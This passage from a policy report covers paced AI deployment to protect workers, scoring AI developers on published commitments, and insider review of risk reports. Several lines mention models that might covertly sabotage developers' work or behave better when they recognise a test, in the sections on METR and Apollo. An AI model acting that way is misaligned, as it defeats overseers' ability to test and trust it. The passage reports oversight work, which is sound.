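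A drafter could write a rule for influence campaigns using the same five parts. The trigger might be a campaign that used the developer's model and reached the highest category of the Breakout Scale. An outside research group would rate the campaign, and the board's safety committee would then order the stop. The stop would block the general release of the developer's next model until the company had published how the operators got around its safeguards and what it had changed. This rule would come too late to prevent the first such campaign, but it would not depend on a laboratory test of persuasion.

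## Slowing deployment to give workers time to adjust

A developer could also slow deployment to help people whose work its models take over. It could continue training models but charge more at first, or sell to fewer customers, so that employers replaced staff over several years instead of all at once.

*Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Lehr and Restrepo (2025), calculates what an AI company should charge if it cares about workers and the public as well as profit. It concludes that such a company should usually charge less than a profit-maximising one, and so deploy more AI. Holding back deployment to protect workers makes sense mainly in the first years and for low-paid work. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which is relevant because he and Lehr also argue against taxing AI.

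### How the model works

Suppose one company has a monopoly on an AI that can do a certain kind of work, such as customer service, without supervision. Employers cannot tell its output from a person's, so they pay the same for either, and the AI's price sets the workers' wage. If staff used to earn $20 an hour and the AI does an hour's work for $13, no employer will pay a person more than $13 an hour.

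Workers in this model stay employed but earn less until they move to other work. About 4% of those remaining move each year, so half are still in the occupation after 17 years.

The company controls how much AI work it supplies at each date. Supplying more lowers the price of that work, and wages with it. The company weighs its profits, the welfare of households (with extra weight on poorer ones) and the stability of the labour market. For stability, it counts every percentage point by which a household's earnings fall below their pre-AI level, even if cheaper goods make up the loss. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that people may notice a pay cut more than lower prices, or that the company may want to avoid public anger.

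A company that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics, under which its margin depends on how easily customers would buy less. Lehr and Restrepo add a multiplier, M:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

M = 1 − μ + μ Σ gₕ(nₕ/q) + λ Σ (1/w̄ₕ)(nₕ/q)

- **P** is the price of a unit of AI work, and **MC** is what it costs the company to supply one more unit.
- **ε** is the percentage by which demand for the AI falls when its price rises by 1%.
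- **μ** is the value the company places on a dollar for the average household, compared with a dollar of profit.
- **gₕ** is how much more than average the company values a dollar for household h. It is positive for poor households and negative for rich ones.
- **nₕ** is how much of this work household h still does, and **q** is how much the AI does.
- **λ** is the weight on stability, and **w̄ₕ** is the household's earnings before AI.
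- **Σ** means adding up over households. The last sum includes only those who earn less than before.

Suppose the AI costs $10 an hour to run and ε is 4. If the company maximises profit (M = 1), its margin is a quarter of the price, so it charges $13.33. If concern for the public lowers M to 0.5, it charges $11.43. If concern for stability raises M to 1.2, it charges $14.29.

Both sums contain the ratio nₕ/q, the amount of human work left relative to AI work. As workers leave and AI spreads, this ratio shrinks towards zero, so the case for a high price weakens.

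### The calibrated results

Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do each job at half the worker's wage. They set both μ and λ at 0.5, so the company would give up $1 of profit to bring the public $2, or to raise the average displaced worker's wages by $2. They take the weights on rich and poor from the progressivity of the US tax system. The planner in the last row is an imaginary government that controls the supply of AI and gives welfare and stability equal weight.

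| What the decision-maker values | Markup over cost at launch | Markup in the long run | Workers' pay at launch, as a share of earlier pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% | 66% |
| Profit and public welfare | 14–15% | About 20% | 57–58% |
| Profit and stability | Above 32%, most for low-paid work | 50% | Above 66% |
| Profit, welfare and stability | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for high-paid | 20% | 67% or 58% |
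| Planner: welfare and stability | 7% for low-paid work, under 1% for high-paid | 0% | 54% or about 50% |

Workers' pay falls further under the planner than under a monopolist that seeks only profit, because the monopolist restricts supply to keep its price up. This already protects workers at customers' expense, so Lehr and Restrepo think adding a tax would hurt customers considerably and help workers only a little.

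Concern for the poor hardly changes the prices, partly because not all low-paid workers live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings that AI could reduce.

The company that values all three aims slows down for low-paid work, but only slightly. Take an occupation whose workers earn 40% of the national average. In a simplified version of the equations, without the weights on rich and poor, workers who made $20 an hour before would get about $13.10 at launch, $12.80 after five years and $12 eventually, so most of the loss comes on the first day. A drafter who wants employers to replace staff in stages would have to slow deployment much more than this plan does.

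In the model, the optimal amount of restraint also falls as AI gets better. When the AI costs only a fifth of the wage, even the company that values stability sets almost the same price as a pure profit-maximiser. This is because the benefits to customers and shareholders grow with the amount of AI in use, but the wage protection from holding back 1% of supply does not. However, wages fall much further in this case, so a developer worried about a sudden shock could reasonably reject the conclusion that it should hold back less.

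### Spreading job losses over time

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers leave at the same rate of 4% a year regardless of how severely AI affects them. If retraining programs can fill up, the speed of deployment matters more. A higher early price would then help, as a hypothetical example shows.

In a hypothetical country, 100,000 call-centre workers each cost their employers $40,000 a year. Some of their jobs are easier to hand to AI than others, so the yearly cost of adapting to the AI is spread evenly between $0 and $40,000 per job. Employers replace a worker when the AI's price plus this cost is below $40,000. Colleges and job centres can move 20,000 people a year into new work.

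| Year | Jobs lost at a constant $10,000 | Still waiting at year's end | Phased price | Jobs lost | Still waiting at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 55,000 | $30,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 35,000 | $25,000 | 12,500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 15,000 | $20,000 | 12,500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | $15,000 | 12,500 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | 12,500 | 0 |

Both policies end with 75,000 jobs lost, but the phased price nearly eliminates the queue. If the colleges could place 75,000 people a year, there would be no queue even without the phased price, and the delay would only cost employers money.

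Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this bottleneck for a whole economy in which AI eventually automates 35% of work. In the model, when adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6 to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, the queue for retraining is longer and more people give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. In a workforce of 170 million, that would be about 14 million people instead of 4 million.

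The faster transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati estimates that the gains outweigh the losses if full adoption raises labour productivity by more than 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who stop working. He compares this with OECD scenarios of 4.1% and 9.4%, so the faster transition may or may not be worthwhile. More capable AI would probably raise productivity more, but it would also displace more people. If AI automates 45% of work, the break-even figure rises to 9.9%.

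Levy Yeyati had to assume how many people a country can retrain in a year because nobody has measured it, so the direction of his result is more reliable than the 26% figure. His two transitions also differ by a decade, while the waiting periods proposed for frontier models would delay the automation of office work by a few months at most.

### What developers have promised

A developer has several ways to slow the effect of its models on jobs.

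| Tool | How it could help workers | Promised or used for that purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher early prices | Employers with less to gain wait | No known promise |
| Staged access | Only some industries or customers can buy at first | No known promise; staged releases have been about misuse |
| Limits on uses | Customers may not use the model to replace certain staff | No known promise |
| Advance notice | Employers, unions and governments can prepare | No known promise; Anthropic supports reporting duties |
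| Steering customers | Employers do more with the same staff | Anthropic says it does this |

Lehr and Restrepo write that OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have deployed cautiously, partly to give the labour market time to adjust. They give no example, and the companies' published plans for workers contain no promise of this kind.

Anthropic comes closest to committing to slow deployment for workers' sake. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that companies like his might steer customers from cutting costs towards new products, which "may buy us some time", and that Anthropic was "actively thinking about this". By June, he was writing that Anthropic "always does as much as it can" to help customers do more with their existing staff. Outsiders could not show that the company had failed to live up to either statement. It would help if Anthropic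 published how many large customers it had advised in this way and what happened to their headcount.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI and expanding benefits automatically when disruption passes a threshold. None of the 20 ideas commits OpenAI to pacing its own deployment, and one of them, a "Right to AI", calls for cheap and widespread access. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

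Price would be a poor basis for a public commitment. In Lehr and Restrepo's results, a company that cares about low-paid workers charges a 33% markup at launch and one that cares only about profit charges 32%, so nobody could tell the two apart by price. The phased price in the call-centre example would also earn the developer much more revenue. A developer could make its motives more believable by giving the extra to the displaced workers.

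A commitment to give advance notice is easier to check than a commitment to slow deployment. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends that employers notify workers' representatives before adopting AI, identify the tasks and groups affected, and bargain over timing. A developer could make this possible by promising to publish, 90 days before selling a product meant to do most of an occupation's work, which tasks it can do and roughly what it will cost. This would not slow a determined employer, but it would give unions and job centres three more months to prepare.

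### Rivals, delay and standing

A developer that raises its prices alone may achieve very little. If a rival sold call-centre AI at $10,000 in the first year, all 75,000 jobs would still be lost. Competition is a stronger objection here than it is to pauses in training, because an employer can change suppliers quickly and may not need a frontier model to answer customers' questions. Lehr and Restrepo find that concern for stability matters more when several companies sell AI, but they assume that all the companies share that concern. Developers could not agree to keep prices high, because that would be price-fixing.

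In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government rules and incentives for every firm to manage the pace of displacement.

Employers face a similar problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose that replacing a $50,000 worker saves an employer $35,000 but costs its industry $17,500 in lost sales. If the industry has ten equal companies, the employer bears only $1,750 of that loss, so it automates more than is best even for the ten companies' owners. Each employer gains by automating regardless of what the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not hold. Of the remedies the paper considers, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In this example,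 the tax would be $15,750 per job, the part of the loss that falls on competitors.

Lehr and Restrepo advise against taxing AI, but they assume a different market, in which a single seller already keeps AI expensive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that employers can buy AI at a low, fixed cost, so the case for a tax is stronger if developers compete hard on price. The case also depends on how much spending actually disappears, because their basic model assumes that the owners who gain from automation buy nothing from the industry.

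Delay also hurts people who would benefit from AI. Amodei expects its greatest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine, and a patient who needs a new drug gains nothing from slower automation of call centres. In principle, a developer can slow automation without delaying medical advances. Lehr and Restrepo find that AI that creates new products without replacing anyone should be priced close to cost. But developers sell general-purpose models, and the same model may help a laboratory design a protein and a bank cut its staff. Developers can set a separate price for a finished product such as a customer-service agent, but it is much harder to charge different prices for different uses when customers have direct access to a model.

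It is also questionable whether a company has the right to set the pace of change in the labour market. The economist Lucia Velasco, quoted in Fortune (2026) on OpenAI's policy ideas, said the company "is the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". Lehr and Restrepo's method shows how much discretion a company would have. They take the weights on rich and poor from the tax system, which voters have at least influenced, but they choose the weight on stability themselves, and that weight is what justifies slowing down. A developer cannot avoid influencing the pace, because charging a low price also affects it. But its discretion is a good reason for it to publish its reasoning and for elected governments to make the larger decisions.

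Governments can also protect workers without slowing AI. Lehr and Restrepo find that the more a tax system redistributes, the less a company needs to slow deployment. Anthropic proposes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, and tax credits for employers that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. It concedes that wage insurance has worked better in American studies than in Canadian and German ones. In Levy Yeyati's model, a productivity gain of 7.2% is needed to justify the faster transition, but doubling retraining capacity lowers this to 3.4%.

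Anthropic's plan would start retraining credits early, but its rules on the pace of displacement may come too late because they would wait for unemployment of about 10%. Levy Yeyati estimates that a worker displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs others in the retraining queue 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 for one displaced five years later. Slowing down is therefore most valuable before the queue builds up. However, acting much earlier is hard to justify while the evidence is thin. As recently as July 2026, Anthropic's own economist saw no divergence in unemployment between occupations, according to Fortune (2026). A government could prepare by passing the rules now and having them take effect at an earlier signal, such as a sharp rise in the number of people waiting for retraining.

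## Scoring companies from what they publish

Outsiders rarely see a developer's board papers or training logs, but anyone can read its policies, safety reports and press releases. Several research groups score each company by comparing these documents with a list of expectations. The scores let a journalist or an investor compare companies that describe themselves in different ways. A score's usefulness depends on how the scorers chose their questions and what they did when a company had published nothing.

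### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the eight White House commitments by the end of 2024. Its method includes most of the steps a scorer needs.

1. **Split the promise into indicators.** An indicator is a question with a definite answer. The commitment on societal risks mentions trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, so Wang and colleagues wrote a question about each. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators.
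2. **Fix what counts as evidence.** A company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, if it names the team and documents that the team has enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies themselves had released, which excluded leaks and news reports.
3. **Collect evidence up to a cut-off date.** They stopped at 31 December 2024. They read each company's main documents, ran a scripted search with the AI search engine Perplexity, and reviewed the pages it found.
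4. **Score.** A company got 1 if the evidence met the criteria and 0 if it did not. Thirty indicators for 16 companies made 480 scores.
5. **Check that scorers agree.** Two authors scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the other 117.
6. **Let the companies respond.** Wang and colleagues did not include this step. The team behind another rating does, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explain. In 2024 it asked companies to submit their own reports, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators.
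7. **Publish the scores with the reasons.** Wang and colleagues released a justification and any supporting sources for every score, so a company or a reader can dispute each one.

The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the yes-or-no items, which is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. About 53% of the final scores were 1, and two people assigning 1s at random at that rate would agree on about half the items (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.50). The team's discussion probably made the final scores more reliable, but a gap of one or two points between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, still means little.

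### What the White House study found

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models |
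| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
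| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two figures for weight security because they scored one company, Palantir, inconsistently. It has no points in their summary, which gives 17%, and all three points in their detailed table, which gives 23%. The inconsistency hardly affects their overall average of 53.3%, which includes Palantir's three points and would be 52.7% without them.

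Companies that score low on security may still be protecting their weights. Publishing details of a security system can help a thief, and the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators with public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

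The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the safety of advanced models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members may take the commitments more seriously, but they are also mostly large companies that can afford staff to write safety documents, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues were generous in giving credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

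Much has changed since the cut-off date. The scorers looked at OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies replaced long ago. Anthropic scored zero on the commitment about society's greatest challenges, which includes training students and workers, but it has since announced an early-career fellowship. A strict scorer might still withhold the point, because Wang and colleagues wanted training that is open to everyone. In California, a company that publishes nothing on some subjects could now be breaking the law as well as lowering its score.

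### What to do about silence

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when they found no documents. For watermarking, however, they gave full points when a commitment did not apply to a company. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received all four points for marking AI-made content. Leaving those four indicators out would have lowered Anthropic's score from 80% to 77% (20 out of 26) and Salesforce's from 50% to 42%. Wang and colleagues gave no such automatic points on weight security to companies that mostly do not build models, although they thought the commitment made little sense for those companies.

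An invented company, Alder, shows how much the treatment of silence can matter.

| Indicator | What Alder has published | Silence counts as failure | Silence left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test major models before release | A report naming the testers | 1 | 1 |
| Only staff who need the weights can reach them | Nothing | 0 | – |
| A programme looks for threats from insiders | Nothing | 0 | – |
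| The company publishes its safety test results | Full results | 1 | 1 |
| The company reports each year on how its models affect jobs | A statement that it has no plans to do so | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **2 of 5, or 40%** | **2 of 3, or 67%** |

Alder's score differs by 27 percentage points between the two columns, although its conduct is the same in both. Its score should be 80% if it has both security measures but hasn't disclosed them, and 40% if it has neither.

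Leaving undisclosed indicators out of the score also rewards Alder for hiding bad news. If Alder deleted its statement about jobs, it would pass two of two indicators and score 100%. When silence counts as failure, deleting the statement doesn't change the score. Counting silence as failure is therefore the better rule for a public score, provided that readers can see how many indicators failed for lack of disclosure, as in "40%, with two of five indicators undisclosed".

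The same calculation is possible for real companies, because Wang and colleagues recorded where they had found no relevant evidence. That was the only reason they gave for ten of Adobe's zeros. Leaving those ten out raises Adobe's score from 37% to 55%. Anthropic had two such zeros, and leaving them out raises its score from 80% to 86%. The gap shrinks from 43 percentage points to 31, so about a quarter of it came from zeros given only because evidence was missing.

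### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgment instead of a fixed rubric. The institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, published this fourth edition in July.

Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They organised it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used news reports as well as company documents. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

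Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. One of them was Stuart Russell, co-author of the classification of societal-scale risks described earlier. Each expert graded whole domains rather than single indicators and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain, then across the six domains.

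Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed with 0.88 and 0.87, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F. The companies did worst in existential safety, where the experts looked for credible plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and gave no company more than a D+.

Experts can consider things that a rubric's author did not foresee. The panel marked xAI down after reports that its Grok model had mass-produced sexual images of children, which a checklist of published policies might not have covered. Experts can also give a serious incident more weight than a missing document.

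However, outsiders cannot repeat the work. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot calculate how often the experts agreed. The experts clearly disagreed about how to grade the governance of companies that had published very little. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that no whistleblower had reported retaliation there either. One expert may have treated the lack of information as a failure and another as a mild point in the company's favour, but the average grade does not show this difference.

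The institute handled secrecy about security differently from Wang and colleagues. It did not grade companies' spending on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This avoids penalizing companies for sensible secrecy, but it also means that a company with terrible security is not marked down for it.

Small differences in these grades mean little, as they do under a rubric. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute reports it as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. If five experts graded each domain, one of them could have raised OpenAI to 2.30 by grading it one step higher in two domains.

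Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers, because businesses that download Mistral's models can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a reasonable complaint about some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from removing safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Meta published a framework while releasing open-weight models.

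### Three other comparisons

**SaferAI's ratings.** In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, and gave vague phrases such as "we may consider" less credit than "we will". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do. These scores are from late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that was scored, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

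For the **Foundation Model Transparency Index**, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the effects of released models. The index is distinctive because companies take part, and seven prepared their own reports for the scorers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of this fall may be due to changes in the indicators, several of which had stricter standards in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the results partly measure willingness to prepare one.

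METR recorded which of nine common elements each of 12 companies' frameworks contained, without grading them. In December 2025 it found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, including Anthropic's, though Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause. It found some form of accountability in all 12. Stelling and colleagues graded the accountability measures and found that seven of the same 12 companies had nothing on internal audit. A checklist like METR's shows which elements exist, but a company can get credit for an element with a single weak sentence.

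The same companies look very different under different methods.

| Company | White House study, evidence to 2024 | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Had not signed | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic's score in the second column is half its score in the first because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues awarded a full point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. Experts can also reach different verdicts when they use the same categories. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but its panel gave Anthropic a B- there. The panel also saw a later version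 of Anthropic's policy, though it criticised that version for weakening the promise to pause.

Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but clearly lower in the Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments, since other raters also give credit for work such as safety research. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for judging how firmly a company has bound itself, and the Index for judging its wider record.

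### How many indicators concern jobs or wider disruption

The scorers check very little about employment. The counts in the table include an indicator, risk or framework only if its published description clearly concerns paid work or a wider social disruption such as deception of the public.

| Instrument | What is available to count | Paid work | Wider social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | 30 indicators | 1: training students and workers | 4: marking AI-made audio and images |
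| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators | 0 | 2: watermarking, and tests for abilities such as running influence operations |
| SaferAI | 4 risk areas that a framework should cover | 0 | 1: harmful manipulation |
| METR | Risks covered by 12 frameworks | 0 frameworks | 2 frameworks: Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's |

A more generous count would include the Index's new indicator on military use, which bears on the balance of power, and the White House indicators on "societal risks" such as bias. Even then, almost nothing would cover jobs. The automation of AI research gets more coverage, appearing in six of the 12 frameworks that METR compared.

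The Transparency Index is a partial exception because it covers the effect of models on the economy. Wan and colleagues found that this was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. But a company can score well on it by publishing bad news, since the Index measures openness rather than results.

These omissions affect companies' incentives. A developer might publish its usage data by occupation every month, pay to retrain call-centre staff and give unions 90 days' notice of a new product. These steps would not clearly raise its grade in the AI Safety Index, and they could earn at most one point out of 30 in the White House study. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its section on current harms leaves out effects on education and the concentration of power, among others, because many are hard to measure or to attribute to one company.

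That is a good reason not to grade developers on the unemployment rate, but a scorer could still grade what they do about it. For example:

- Does the company publish usage data by occupation on a fixed schedule?
- Has it promised a minimum period of notice before it sells a product that can do most of an occupation's work?
- Does a committee of its board receive figures on jobs?
- Does it report how influence campaigns have used its models, including campaigns that it caught late?

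A scorer could answer the first two questions from public documents. The third would need a statement from the company, and the answer to the last would depend partly on how honest the company was about what it had missed.

### What a score can hide

A company can publish a good policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework promised to share such results. Scorers who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise. Wang and colleagues' rules would have excluded the former staff and anonymous sources behind the reports about OpenAI's 20% compute pledge. The Future of Life Institute can use such reports, but it also has to assume that companies' official statements are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns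 that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

The people who choose the indicators also have opinions and interests. One of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, organised that statement. A careful company could reasonably think such a ban unworkable, but it would lose credit for not endorsing the statement. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check G42's.

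A high average score can hide a single gap serious enough to undermine a company's other commitments. A company that passed every indicator in the White House study except the three on the security of its model weights would score 27 out of 30, or 90%, higher than any real company did. But a thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards and use it for whatever the company had forbidden.

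The AI Safety Index has a milder form of this problem. Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps offset its D+ for existential safety. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+ and Google DeepMind a D.

A scorer could instead name a few essential indicators in advance, such as protection against theft, and cap the overall grade of any company that fails one. But companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, so a cap would often penalize them for withholding those details. To avoid this, the scorer would have to accept an outside auditor's confirmation in place of published details, and the auditor would need access to the company's systems.

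## Checking from inside the company

An outsider can learn more than a company publishes by reading its unredacted reports, auditing its records, working in its offices or talking to its staff. Access generally gets deeper in that order. The company usually keeps some control over what the public finds out, unless staff speak without its permission.

### Reading the unredacted report

A reviewer who has the full text of a risk report can tell whether the public version is a fair summary. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately thought AI might have more than doubled the speed of its research, which the public learned only because METR had read the private version. Reviewers can also ask questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of the February 2026 report drew on five passages missing from the public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal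 review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's policy makes an outside review compulsory when a risk report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with it.

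The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so the executives cannot avoid a review by calling their redactions minor. The trust can also ask for a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

The first condition became harder to apply in November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met based on future models, not current ones. Read literally, the rule would let Anthropic publish a heavily redacted report on its current models without any outside review. But the policy's table of planned safeguards lists outside review at this threshold, which supports a stricter reading, and Anthropic has invited reviews when it did not have to. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by stating that the rule now applies to every report.

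Anthropic requires reviewers to know how tests of AI can mislead and to have reasons to be candid, so a firm that gets all its income from Anthropic and similar companies is unsuitable. The organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

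The timetable is weaker. Suppose the chief executive and the officer approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the trust the next day. Anthropic must give it to the reviewers by 9 March and will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. That makes their comments due by 8 April, more than five weeks after the executives' decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and says it may require this later. METR's reviews of the February and August reports took longer than 30 days and came out in May and November.

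Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic asks them to judge both its reasoning and its redactions, and to say whether any redaction matters to a point they dispute.

### What the reviews of 2026 found

METR published at least three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. The first, in March, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In the other two, in May and November, METR accepted that the risk from automated research was low but criticised Anthropic's survey evidence and questioned whether its models were still below the threshold.

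Anthropic planned changes to its February report in response to the criticism, so METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that took account of the planned changes. METR recommends the original review to readers. Publishing both is good practice, because a company could otherwise correct its mistakes before the public learned of them.

METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once, looking for risks from the AI agents they use internally. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR was able to state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

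Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment of the company have led to a dispute with British MPs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that its redactions made them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's fear of helping other developers is a good argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the text to a few legislators in confidence, unless it expects them to leak it. Until somebody else sees the evidence, the public has to rely on METR's judgment alone, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's.

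### Auditing the procedure

Anthropic has also promised to have a third party check, roughly once a year, whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. In the policy, Anthropic describes this check as covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

An auditor of this kind would check company records to see whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted report, whether the board got its quarterly updates on complaints, and whether both executives approved the risk report with the internal criticism in front of them. Outsiders can't check these things from published documents, but an auditor could check most of them from emails and meeting minutes without knowing much about AI.

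A company can pass such an audit after making a terrible decision. If the two executives read a report, approved it on time and sent it to the right people, they followed the procedure, even if the report badly underestimated a danger. An external reviewer might catch the error in the report but would probably not notice if the board had never received it. The two checks complement each other, so Anthropic would be wrong to cite one in place of the other.

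The policy also sets looser rules for the procedural check than for external review. It does not require the trust to approve the auditor, sets no conflict-of-interest test, and does not promise to publish the result. Applying the rules for external reviewers to auditors would fix all three gaps.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late cannot catch some of the worst problems. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and habits, which nobody can test by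 sending questions to a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer with access close to that of an employee. The evaluator can examine how a model behaved throughout its training, which uses of it the company's monitors missed, and what staff did after an alarm. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators, and on 12 September Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

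### METR at Anthropic

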